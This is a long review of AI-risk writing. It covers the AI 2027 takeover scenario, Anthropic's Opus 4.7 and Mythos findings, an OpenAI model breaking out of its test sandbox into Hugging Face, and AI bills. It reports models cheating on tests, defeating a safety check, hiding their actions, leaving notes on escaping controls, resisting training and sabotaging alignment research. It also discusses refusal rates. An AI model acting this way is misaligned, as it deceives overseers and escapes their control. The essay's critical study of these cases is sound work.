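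*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much of the same ground but divides the argument differently, with a separate claim that some AI systems will detect whether they are in training or in use.

The estimated risk depends heavily on the number of steps in the argument and on small changes in the probability of each. If an argument has five steps, a probability of 0.8 for each gives a product of about 0.33, roughly four times the 0.08 that results from 0.6 for each. Someone who calls every step "likely" could mean either.

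Critics of this method say it pushes the answer down, a mistake Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. The multiplication is correct as long as each probability takes the earlier steps as given, but people find it hard to imagine a world in which those steps have already happened. If power-seeking systems had just done $1 trillion of damage, the idea that they might take over would seem much less far-fetched than it does today. A reader who writes 0.6 at every step when 0.8 would be right ends up with a quarter of the true risk. People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities, so each extra step tends to lower the result. The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. Carlsmith's own example is a developer who releases a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

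Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, raised a deeper objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith had asked what must happen for a catastrophe to occur. Lifland thought it better to ask what must happen for humanity to reach a position where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The choice of question can change the estimate a lot. In an invented example where five things must all go right for people to be safe, and each has a 0.8 chance, the chance of safety is 0.33 and the risk is 67%. Giving each step a 0.8 chance is optimistic here but pessimistic in Carlsmith's argument, where it would still produce a lower risk.

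In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that a single overall guess can also mislead, because it can hide how many things have to be true. He redid the calculation with three premises and again got about 5%, although he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in six. Another commenter objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which seemed very high. These objections are strong enough that nobody should rely on the 5% figure, but the premises are still useful for finding out where two people disagree, as Carlsmith intended.

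### Alexander's numbers

Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do 90% of knowledge work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He separates when AI could do the work from when it actually does, because regulation and staff training take time. He thinks there is an even chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of AGI. For each forecast, he gives the best arguments he knows for a higher and a lower figure, and he gives some weight to the view that AI is a normal technology.

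If companies did only as much safety work as ordinary business incentives encourage, he thinks there would be a 50% chance that the first AI systems humans could no longer stop would want to eliminate humanity. Given the work companies are actually doing, he puts the chance at 20%. Much of the difference comes from his hope that an AI no smarter than the best human researchers could solve alignment before those systems arrive, since companies could run millions of copies of it. He worries that such an AI might deliberately do the research badly.

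He also gives that 20% as his p(doom), the community's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. But if AI doesn't eliminate humanity, he sees a further 30% chance that it permanently curtails human potential in some other way, or that a nuclear war or an engineered disease does so on the way to superintelligence. Thirty per cent of the remaining 80% is 24%, so his total chance of an existential catastrophe is about 44%, more than twice his p(doom).

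Alexander is unusually open about how rough his 20% p(doom) is. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in AI development, and says this should lower his p(doom), perhaps to 12%. He leaves it at 20%, partly because he thinks a pause would mostly delay the danger and partly because figures as exact as 18% annoy people. He also admits that he may be attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

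### Trend lines, bets and invented dialogues

Engineers and investors routinely work with uncertain estimates, and "25% by 2027" gives them a specific claim to dispute, which "soon" does not. Trend lines have a similar appeal. *AI 2027* uses one from METR, which found that the length of coding tasks AI can handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. Kokotajlo's team wrote that if the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI could do, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person years.

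A steady four-month doubling would fall far short of that. If an AI could manage a one-hour task in March 2025, six doublings over two years would bring it to 64-hour tasks, or eight working days. Reaching even one working year, about 2,000 hours, takes eleven doublings. The rest of the growth has to come from the assumption that the doublings keep getting faster. The team stated this assumption, but a reader looking at a rising curve can easily miss it.

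Bets are supposed to show whether people believe the probabilities they state. After Alexander gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027, a reader of Astral Codex Ten offered odds of three to one. Someone who accepted would lose $1,000 or win $3,000, which breaks even at 25%. The reader proposed to settle the bet by whether employment in knowledge work was collapsing by the end of 2027, but others objected that Alexander had not predicted that. If AGI by 2027 has a 25% chance, and half of the jobs going to AI within another three years also has a 25% chance, the chance of both is about 6%. People then argued about what counts as knowledge work, whether to count jobs or types of job, and who should hold the money. Even without a settled bet, the exchange was useful because it showed that someone can accept the 25% estimate and still expect to see little change by the end of 2027.

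Another problem with bets on catastrophe is that the winner may not survive to collect. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI 2027*, a reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. The reader conceded that the bet wouldn't work for people certain that doom or utopia would soon follow AGI, but considered that view very extreme.

A writer can use an invented dialogue to raise the reader's objection and answer it immediately. *AI 2027* includes a short one, set in 2028. One speaker says that people can't trust the safety evidence because superintelligent AIs wrote it. The other replies that nothing bad has happened and accuses the first of grasping at straws. The exchange is believable. But unlike anyone in a real argument, the reader already knows that the worried speaker is right, because the narrator has described what the AIs are secretly doing.

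### The making of AI 2027

The dated scenario is the most ambitious of these devices. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI, where he wrote detailed internal reports about how the race for AGI might unfold. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He had already written one scenario, the 2021 blog post *What 2026 Looks Like*, which anticipated American controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT. It also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. Few writers on AI could point to even one good forecast, but one is only modest evidence of skill, because people remember the 2021 predictions that came true and forget the rest.

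Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* with Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Alexander. Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, and Dean was a Harvard student who knew about AI hardware. Alexander volunteered to rewrite their material in an engaging style. The website credits him with the fun parts of the story and the others with the boring parts. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he took no credit for the forecast or for most of the writing. He hoped his fame would get people to listen to Kokotajlo, and compared himself to a Hollywood actor talking about a famine beside an aid expert.

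The team wrote the story one period at a time, each time asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 people. Separate research papers give the reasoning behind the dates, the speed of progress and the AI systems' goals. Optional boxes explain technical points, and a panel of figures shows OpenBrain's revenue, spending and electricity use, as an investor briefing would.

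### What happens in the scenario

OpenBrain decides to build AI that is good at AI research, so that each model helps make the next. The scenario measures the resulting speedup with a multiplier, where 3 means the company improves its algorithms three times as fast as its human researchers would alone.

| Date in the scenario | Development at OpenBrain | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with research | 1.5 |
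| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 outperforms the best human programmers | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of the human staff can no longer usefully contribute | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

In the scenario AI 2027, China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February 2027. China's leading company, DeepCent, stays a few months behind OpenBrain, which keeps OpenBrain under pressure. OpenBrain's safety team then finds circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company. Agent-4 thinks about deception surprisingly often, and it does better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been using its abilities to sabotage them. In October, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and a committee of company leaders and government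 officials has to decide whether to stop using the system.

The story then splits. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most of the American government, and December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control. Life improves for a while. In 2028, the economy booms, new medicines arrive weekly, and people joke about those who had predicted disaster. Meanwhile, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart agree to support each other against the humans and use the fear of war to build factories and weapons. In Alexander's summary, a misaligned AI moves against humanity as early as 2030, once it no longer needs people to run the economy.

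The team wrote the other ending, "slowdown", to show how humans might most plausibly stay in control from the same starting point, but they don't recommend it as a plan. Alexander expected that, by default, even successful alignment would leave power with a few dozen technology executives and officials.

The race ending explains very well how a takeover could happen without a robot army in the early chapters. But the story's year of good news before the disaster also makes the argument hard to test, because a believer can say that good news in real life fits the story.

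### The arguments over its date and model

The title *AI 2027* was easy to misread. The website called the scenario the team's best guess, but Alexander told his readers at the launch that the team only "sort of" thought things would move so fast. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year, but his median estimate had already moved to 2028, and the others had later medians. Alexander suggested treating the story as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile, and said they had kept 2027 partly because it would have been annoying to change. The team added a clarification to the website in November 2025, and in January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post to correct common misunderstandings of its forecasts.

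In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that vague forecasts are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people something specific to examine. Each added detail makes a story less likely, but often makes it feel more likely. Carlsmith's critics complained that splitting an argument into steps makes readers underestimate the risk. A scenario joins the steps into a story, which can make readers overestimate the risk.

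FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting group that co-wrote the timelines paper, objected to the model behind the date. It had expected an AI better than the best programmers to take about three times as long as Kokotajlo's team did. In July 2025, Kokotajlo's team pushed the model's median back by 18 months. In December, it replaced a graph of AI progress because it had made a mistake in generating the original curve, and it added a trajectory that actually came from the model. The incorrect curve had been on the site for eight months and was probably among the most persuasive things there for engineers.

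Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, reject the whole genre of speculative non-fiction about AGI, complaining that it treats the technology as a kind of magic solvent for human institutions. *AI 2027* is a partial exception. In its scenario, procurement rules slow the Pentagon's adoption of AI, Congress issues subpoenas, and the oversight committee comes within a vote or so of stopping. But the technology moves too fast for all of these institutions, and if the scenario overestimates that speed, they would have much more time to respond.

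### How the authors graded it

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the things they could measure was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario (AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026)). If events from April 2025 onward continued at that pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive around March 2028 instead of March 2027, and superintelligence around May 2029 instead of December 2027. This calculation is crude because the scenario expects progress to accelerate. Still, people who had dismissed the scenario as fantasy would probably have expected a much longer delay.

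An earlier outside review was more favorable on one measure. The scenario forecast that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, by mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) noted that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 82% by the end of September. By late February 2026 the test was in doubt, because OpenAI said that leading models had been trained on some of its problems.

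The 65% also combines very different results. The score for how quickly AI was speeding up AI research was just 17%. In a discussion on Newman's Second Thoughts, one of the graders said this was mostly because they had changed their minds about the size of the speed-up, and much less because of its growth. Another score, of 80%, averaged AI companies' revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, with their market value.

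The *AI 2027* team deserves credit for publishing predictions precise enough to fail and then giving itself a middling mark. Others have also begun grading forecasts. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026), for example, grades an earlier essay on AGI. But the *AI 2027* forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly extended existing trends, and the team had warned that everything after that was much less certain. Its grade for 2025 therefore provides a fair amount of evidence about the speed of AI progress, but almost no evidence about whether a system like Agent-4 would turn against its makers.

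### What a summary loses

Carlsmith's report is dozens of pages long, and most people who know its conclusion probably learned it secondhand. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum that began as a study project, explains the method in one clear sentence. It then says that advanced AI "has a roughly 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2070" and that Carlsmith later raised his estimate above 10%.

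In the report, Carlsmith calls his 5% forecast for 2070 a "highly-unstable, subjective estimate" and hopes that readers will care more about the arguments than the number. He doubts the estimate because very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and because the friends and colleagues he discusses AI with are heavily selected for being worried about it.

The change in what the 5% refers to is more serious. Carlsmith estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which misaligned AI seeks power and all six of his premises hold. He excluded cases in which AI gives the wrong people too much power and cases in which misaligned AI does damage without seeking power. He also called estimates based on his premises lower bounds even for power-seeking AI, and would have added a percentage point or two for cases that didn't quite fit them. The summary's sentence presents his estimate as the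 chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI of any kind. A reader who took it at face value would think Carlsmith was less worried about AI than he was.

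## How the newsletters cover the frontier labs

The essays and scenarios mostly argue about AI systems that companies might build. Outsiders depend heavily on system cards to learn about existing systems, and the companies write these cards about their own products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 with a 232-page card, much too long for a reporter to digest that day. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), published the same day, covered the improved coding and vision and the company's admission that the model was weaker than Claude Mythos, which Anthropic was keeping from the public over safety concerns.

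Mowshowitz published his three-part review between 20 and 22 April, after finishing his Mythos review on 14 April. The first part covers most of the card, and the second covers the model's abilities and users' reactions. The third covers model welfare, the question of whether an AI has experiences that could go well or badly for it.

### What he takes from the card

In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz goes through the card's first six sections in order, comparing each result with those for Mythos and Opus 4.6, the previous public version. He skips ahead where nothing has changed, and tells readers that he reads the repetitive parts so they don't have to.

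Mowshowitz's coverage includes many results that are awkward for Anthropic. When Anthropic gave the model problems it couldn't solve honestly, with no prompt warning it against cheating, it cheated 45% of the time. In 7.8% of training episodes, an error gave the grading process access to the reasoning the model writes before answering. If developers grade that reasoning, a model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, and the reasoning is then no longer a good way to catch misbehavior. Mowshowitz called the error a big deal but presumed Anthropic would fix it in the next version.

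The most alarming material Mowshowitz found was about Mythos. Anthropic had described several cases in which Mythos misbehaved during ordinary work. In one, a safety check stopped working and left Mythos unable to install something it needed, so it spent about 70 exchanges trying roughly 25 ways around the restriction. In another, it tried to overwrite a colleague's code without being asked. After a check blocked it three times, it wrote a command to defeat the check. Mowshowitz thought an employer would obviously have to fire a person who did some of these things.

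Mowshowitz's verdict on Opus 4.7 is also much more pessimistic than Anthropic's. The release announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, called the model "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior". Mowshowitz concluded from the same findings that Claude remains "importantly misaligned" and that Anthropic had made no progress towards methods that would work on far more capable systems. Both could be right, since Anthropic was describing how the model behaves now and he was worried about what the same faults would do later. But he asserts, without arguing for it, that the faults will grow into bigger trouble, so readers who doubted that claim in the essays have no new reason to accept it.

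He also works fast enough to make small mistakes. In his list of the main findings on alignment, he mistakenly compares Opus 4.7 with itself, describing it as broadly similar on misuse.

### The tests he doubts

Mowshowitz thought many of the safety tests had become too easy. Opus 4.7 refused 0.28% of harmless requests, down from 0.71% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had added a supposedly harder set of harmless requests, but the model refused only 0.01% of those, so he doubted they were harder. On new tests about elections, every model scored about 100%. He compared this to a final exam, where he thinks even an A student should usually score about 50, because a teacher learns little when everyone gets a perfect score. He would keep the old tests only to catch something badly wrong.

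Mowshowitz is less convincing about eating disorders. Anthropic had criticized the model for listing the foods with the most protein per calorie to someone who had earlier described unhealthy dieting. Mowshowitz replied that he had looked for such a list himself and that refusing would be dumb. But his search lacked the earlier signs of unhealthy dieting that worried Anthropic.

He rejected outright a method that misled the model about how closely the AI it was judging was related to Claude, because he thought current models would detect the deception. He proposed instead giving the model real transcripts from Claude and its competitors, then comparing its scores with those of a different judge.

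Anthropic had also asked Mythos whether the card's summary of the alignment findings was fair, and Mythos answered that it was, if a bit mild in places. Mowshowitz pointed out that the question covered only whether the summary matched Anthropic's internal investigations, which could themselves have missed something. Drake Thomas of Anthropic defended the idea, arguing that outsiders can more easily trust that a company hasn't lied about a model's answer than trust the company's own judgement on a messy question where it has an interest in the result. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research asked how Mythos would respond to a deliberately unreasonable summary. Mowshowitz agreed that a check is only useful if changing the facts changes the answer. He asked Anthropic to let selected outsiders question Mythos at length while the model had access to internal information.

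He gave more attention than most reporters would to a test of decision theory, the study of rational choice. Anthropic wanted to know which theory its models lean towards, because this may affect whether copies of a model cooperate with each other. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the world, and causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. Anthropic left out functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky helped develop and which says an agent should choose as if it were choosing for everything that reasons the same way. Yudkowsky noted that a skilled reader could still look for that theory's pattern in the answers. The post also includes a suggestion that the models that reason better are moving towards something this test can't measure. Nobody designed the test to detect functional decision theory, so this is a lot to read into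 the results, especially for people who already favour the theory.

### Users' reactions

In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, Mowshowitz lists benchmark results from Anthropic and outside testers, then quotes dozens of users. Some thought the model was the best they had used, while others found it lazy, argumentative or worse than its predecessor. Kelsey Piper's private test was to show each new model 1,000 words of her unpublished fiction and ask who wrote them. Opus 4.7 was the first to name her, and it did so five times out of five in its most careful setting.

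Mowshowitz sided with the model's admirers. He conceded that Anthropic seemed to have released it too early in some ways. But he mostly blamed users for the complaints about ignored instructions, and advised them to explain why their task was worth doing or go back to the old version.

One commenter objected that people, not the model, should decide which tasks are worthwhile, and that refusing dull ones conveniently saves Anthropic money. The same commenter looked up costs on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. Opus 4.7 scored 75.8% at $7.43 a task, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 74.0% at $1.52, so Anthropic's model cost almost five times as much for nearly the same score. Mowshowitz had given many scores but no cost comparison like this one, which would have helped an engineer choosing between the two.

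### Model welfare and the replies from Anthropic

The third post, *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, is much harsher. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 about its situation, the model rated its circumstances at 4.5 out of 7, higher than any earlier model had. The company judged that the model seemed broadly settled, but admitted that it couldn't tell healthy calm from a trained habit of ignoring the model's own interests. Mowshowitz guesses that the model had learned which answers Anthropic wants and was mostly lying. In 99% of interviews, it warned that its reports might be meaningless because they came from training. In longer interviews, where it could see a draft of the card, it refused consent to any training that would stop it from expressing distress. Users had also caught it repeating, almost word for word, phrases that Anthropic had written into Claude's instructions a year earlier.

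His guess is hard to test because he treats calm answers as a sign that the model is hiding something. When Anthropic reported that the answers didn't follow a template, he accepted this as a good sign but added that a cleverer model would vary them anyway. He asked Opus 4.7, which agreed with him, though he concedes that it may have been telling him what he wanted to hear. A commenter rejected the entire subject, arguing that animals evolved pain because it helped them survive and that nothing comparable shaped AI.

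Mowshowitz asked Anthropic for quite a lot:

- Let the model end conversations in every product, and not only in chat.
- Stop inserting reminders into its conversations.
- Remove the prohibitions in its instructions one at a time, to see which it still needs.
- Give outsiders more of the welfare assessment to do.
- Keep old models available, starting with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which the company was about to retire.

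Anthropic's staff responded to criticism, but the replies he prints were addressed to other people. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, answered Janus, a pseudonymous critic of how the labs treat their models. Olah said that Opus 4.7's stated concern about training for cheerful self-reports was about an abstract possibility. He said he knew of no training that he would expect to make the reports dishonest, and that the welfare team would investigate. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, had complained that the model often skipped thinking before replying. Sean Strong, a product manager at Anthropic, replied to him and promised to improve it.

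Mowshowitz added Olah's explanation, which weakened one of his main pieces of evidence, to his discussion of the card. He also told readers that an earlier draft had sounded more certain than he was. Neither reply met any of his requests. In November, Anthropic's retirement of old models was still one of the few subjects he put in bold in the weekly roundup.

### Commentary and reporting

In his three posts, Mowshowitz interprets a published document and public reactions to it. Piper's work on OpenAI's exit agreements was reporting, because she revealed something the company had kept secret.

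In May 2024, while at Vox, Piper reported that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that the promise existed. People who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which in some cases was most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead *AI 2027*, had left without signing.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should not have been there, and that he hadn't known about it. Piper then published a second article based on leaked documents, including company papers with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, released them from the promise unless the promise was mutual, and dropped the clause from its standard exit papers.

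To uncover this, Piper needed people who would take a financial risk to talk to her, because it could not be found in public documents. Her ties to the community probably helped, since several of the safety researchers who left OpenAI around then had the same social circles. She also had the backing of an established publication when she questioned the company.

Mowshowitz talks to people inside the labs, but his rules protect them more than a newspaper's would. Reporters and sources normally agree on confidentiality before the source speaks, and the reporter may publish a remark that the source later regrets. Mowshowitz also accepts requests for confidentiality made afterward, though he reminds people that other journalists won't. If he suspects that someone meant a remark to be private, he asks. He tries to avoid making sources regret talking to him, and people who don't want to appear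 in the newsletter at all can ask him to leave out their names. He also practises "glomarization", which means taking care that his silence doesn't reveal a secret.

People presumably speak more frankly to Mowshowitz under these rules, but readers can't tell who has influenced what they are reading. He held back the welfare post for a day because he was "having some good conversations" about it, and never said with whom. Readers weighing his more cautious final version might want to know whether he was talking to people at Anthropic or to its critics. A newspaper editor can ask a reporter who the sources are and look for conflicts of interest that the public can't see. A self-employed writer has nobody to do this unless he finds someone. Mowshowitz, who also sells consulting by the hour, does say that he has signed no agreement whose existence he has to hide.

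### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some of their safeguards off when the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI said its models were responsible.

The economics blog Marginal Revolution published *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) the next day, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes mainly for other programmers, published a post the same day. Mowshowitz published roughly 7,000 words within about two days, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. Writers could respond this quickly because the two companies had already published the basic facts. *An OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face to help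 it cheat*, from Understanding AI, a newsletter that reads more like a news service, wrongly dated OpenAI's announcement to Wednesday.

Early on, several writers focused on who had access to which AI models. Hugging Face had asked leading commercial models for help, but their safeguards misclassified the request as an attack, so the company used a Chinese model that it could run itself. The Marginal Revolution writer, who had first suspected China or Russia of the break-in, enjoyed the irony. Willison thought the episode helped make the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was making software harder to secure. Mowshowitz pointed out that the Chinese model helped only after the attackers had succeeded, by going through the logs and speeding up the clean-up. He also doubted that giving everyone better defensive tools would help, because attackers would get them too.

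Alexander went further in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, accusing Hugging Face of spin. The company benefits when people like open models, and its chief executive had shared posts that credited the Chinese model with a "heroic stand". Alexander scolded Tyler Cowen, the co-founder of Marginal Revolution, for believing this account. Alexander and Mowshowitz had no source at either company and corrected the popular story by working out the order of events.

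The newsletters relied on Reuters for new facts. Three people familiar with the matter told its reporters that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's controls. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quoted this and Reuters's caveat that it could not establish whether the notes were linked to the agent that attacked Hugging Face. Astral Codex Ten quoted the same passage without the caveat. Alexander had just praised the article for its new information about the breach, so his readers would naturally have assumed that the notes were part of the breach.

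The writers also differed over what the breach meant. Alexander began his first post, Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, with the facts that made it less alarming, such as that the test was about hacking and that OpenAI had removed some of the usual restraints. He then called it a textbook case of misalignment, because the model had pursued success at a task in a way its makers didn't intend. *AI 2027* had argued that training on long tasks would have this effect, so he was finding support for a scenario he had helped write. Mowshowitz also blamed training, and faulted OpenAI for treating an alignment failure as a security failure. He argued that a better sandbox would not be enough, because more capable models would eventually escape that one too. Linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, focused more on remedies, and asked for outside auditors to watch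 the models that companies use internally, compulsory logs for untested ones, and a public report whenever something this serious happens.

Buck Shlegeris warned people who worry about misalignment not to claim too much. In a post that Astral Codex Ten reprinted, he suspected that OpenAI had given some of these models no alignment training. If so, the breach couldn't show that such training fails. Alexander found the warning useful but noted that Shlegeris was guessing about the training.

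A timeline published in August made the question more pressing. Willison (2026) had described a model cheating on a test, but on 8 August he wrote that the model had probably still been in training, and that this might be key to explaining what went wrong. If he is right, the breach is stronger evidence of the danger of training capable models than of how finished products will behave. It would still support Alexander's argument about where bad goals come from.

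Alexander's clearest error was misidentifying the model. He reported a rumour that it was GPT-6, then later in the post used that name as if it were confirmed. OpenAI later described the model as a research prototype it had never meant to release, and Alexander apologized near the middle of his second post. Mowshowitz called the model "Galaxy" in case the rumour was false, but he used the same nickname for a misbehaving model that OpenAI had described a day earlier. Although he noted that they might be different models, the shared name made the two disclosures look like one story. When further details came out, Mowshowitz wrote in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that each new batch "somehow makes things seem worse".

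### Do they favour Anthropic?

These writers have reasons to go easy on Anthropic. Clark co-founded it, Carlsmith works there, and the others share friends with its staff, some of whom read the newsletters. Alexander jokingly calls the wider circle "our conspiracy" and says Shakeel Hashim "helps lead the media arm" of it. But in his first post about the breach, he also linked to a template for writing to members of Congress, which a news reporter would not normally do.

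Alexander's treatment of an open letter partly supports the charge. More than 1,000 employees of frontier labs had asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Dario Amodei's signature was missing at first but appeared later. Alexander thought that either Amodei had not wanted to pressure his employees or the organizers had kept him out of it, and congratulated him in either case. He first suspected political manoeuvring behind Altman's missing signature, and only then acknowledged that Altman's reasons might be the same as Amodei's. Yet he also gave a 30% chance to the theory that both men's companies were secretly behind the letter.

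In the same post he quoted Fiora Starlight, who blames OpenAI's repeated failures on a lack of respect for the minds it is training and hopes that Anthropic will leave it far behind. Alexander called this controversial and said most people thought the labs were about equally reckless. He then presented the view of Beth Barnes of METR, who praised OpenAI for testing models with their safeguards lowered and for not training them in a way that could teach them to hide bad intentions. Anthropic's accident with Opus 4.7 risked teaching a model to hide such intentions. Starlight's contrast between the labs also looks weaker now that Anthropic has admitted Claude broke into three organizations' systems during tests.

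Alexander used evidence against Anthropic when it suited his argument. Astral Codex Ten argued that an AI can know it is breaking the rules, citing a case in which Mythos found the answers to a test it was taking and researchers reading its internal states saw it considering how to hide what it had done.

Mowshowitz answers the charge by writing that Anthropic "gets held to a higher standard than other AI labs", and he thinks it should be. He applied that standard to model welfare, thanking the company for being the only lab to take the subject seriously but telling it that its assessment was too trusting and that it would have to spend real money to prove that it cared. He argued that with annual revenue running at $30 billion, it could easily afford to keep its old models available. He was writing before Anthropic's public listing, and a listed company may find that kind of spending harder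 to justify to its shareholders. He also rejected the most extreme attacks on the company, including some by Janus that he considered inaccurate and unhelpful.

Mowshowitz is gentler about Anthropic's motives than about its results. He says he doesn't believe it deliberately trained the model to score well on welfare. He also thanks OpenAI for being open about its problems, but suggests that it chose a calm tone to avoid accusations of hype, and holds it responsible for that choice. Some of the difference is fair, because Anthropic volunteered the stories about Mythos, whereas Hugging Face had already gone to the police before OpenAI said anything, as one of the people he quotes pointed out. He may also have private reasons to trust Anthropic's intentions, but his source rules would probably prevent him from sharing them.

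Mowshowitz was least demanding about Anthropic's rules for releasing models. In February 2026, the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause. Two months later, he accepted Anthropic's reasoning that Opus 4.7 could not have crossed the policy's danger thresholds if the stronger Mythos had not. He complained that the list of main risks still left out hacking, but didn't mention the dropped pledge in any of the three posts. That doesn't mean he approved of the change, since a review of one model is not the obvious place to reargue a policy. But the pledge was relevant to deciding whether to release a model, and the posts were broad enough to include decision theory.

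One of his readers was more suspicious and called it "frog-boiling" to judge a new model against a stronger one that the public can't use, because each release could then move closer to the restricted model while the company claimed nothing had changed. The objection made little difference for hacking this time, since Opus 4.7 scored about the same as Opus 4.6 on the standard tests. It would matter a lot for a later model that was much better at hacking than anything on sale but still slightly worse than Mythos.

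## How the newsletters argue about regulation, pausing and rival views

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because no law required the company to keep it. Many of these writers want governments to make some of the labs' promises legally binding, and they study the bills that would do so. They agree much less about whether AI companies should slow down or stop, and some of the best-known writers opposed each other on that question in late 2026.

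### Reading the bill

Mowshowitz calls his method "RTFB", after "RTFM", a rude programmers' acronym for reading the manual. He reads the whole bill, restates each part in plain language, comments on it, and then responds to claims about the bill. He did this more than once for SB 1047, a California bill on the most expensive AI models, including in his *Guide to SB 1047* of August 2024.

The bill covered developers who spent over $100 million on the computing power to train a model, or over $10 million on training an existing one further. They would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Opponents often presented this as a threat to start-ups. Mowshowitz began his short summary by telling everyone below the thresholds that the law wouldn't apply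 to them.

The thresholds also help in judging the direct costs. If the safety plan and audits cost a developer $2 million, to take an invented figure, they would add at most 2% to the cost of training a model from scratch. Indirect costs, such as the loss of useful models that a developer's lawyers block out of caution, are much harder to estimate from the text.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that August that the bill required a "kill switch" in every model above the threshold, and that programmers would hesitate to build on open models (ones that anybody can download) if someone might delete them. Many opponents shared this complaint, but the text the legislature passed at the end of the month doesn't support it. The bill limited a "full shutdown" to training and to models and modified versions "controlled by a developer", which excludes copies on other people's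 computers.

Li could have made a better argument from the same text. Developers also had to take reasonable care that modified versions of their models wouldn't cause critical harm, and they couldn't release a model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. A company can't supervise what strangers do with a downloaded model, so these requirements might well have prevented some open releases.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because its thresholds depended on a model's size and cost rather than how people would use it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, are milder. They mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

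Two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz described it as essentially a federal version of SB 53 and RAISE, with a new power to order emergency shutdowns. He disliked its permanent ban on state rules, especially because he thought nobody could enforce the bill if the one Commerce Department official in charge of enforcement wasn't interested. He also noted that the bill wouldn't require companies to keep catastrophic risk below any particular level. But he said he hadn't yet read the bill in full and couldn't say whether it was worthwhile.

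Mowshowitz was surer about the quarrel over open models, which had started again at once. The first analysis he saw came from someone who had asked Anthropic's Fable model about the bill. This person accepted that the bill didn't "kill open source" but still called it awful, because a regulator could move the thresholds. Mowshowitz replied that no law can deal with catastrophic risks if it also lets anyone publish any open model, whatever officials decide. He is right if the danger comes from the model being public, since nobody can recall a published model. People who think society can deal with the danger in other ways, such as making power grids harder to attack, wouldn't accept that the law has to choose between the two.

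Mowshowitz doesn't trust officials with every power, either. In June, the White House used export controls to shut down Fable and another Anthropic model over a supposed jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). According to *AI #173*, the jailbreak was a request to fix some code, and Anthropic couldn't have removed that ability without making the model useless to programmers. The episode is a good reason to care who would hold the FRONTIER Act's shutdown power.

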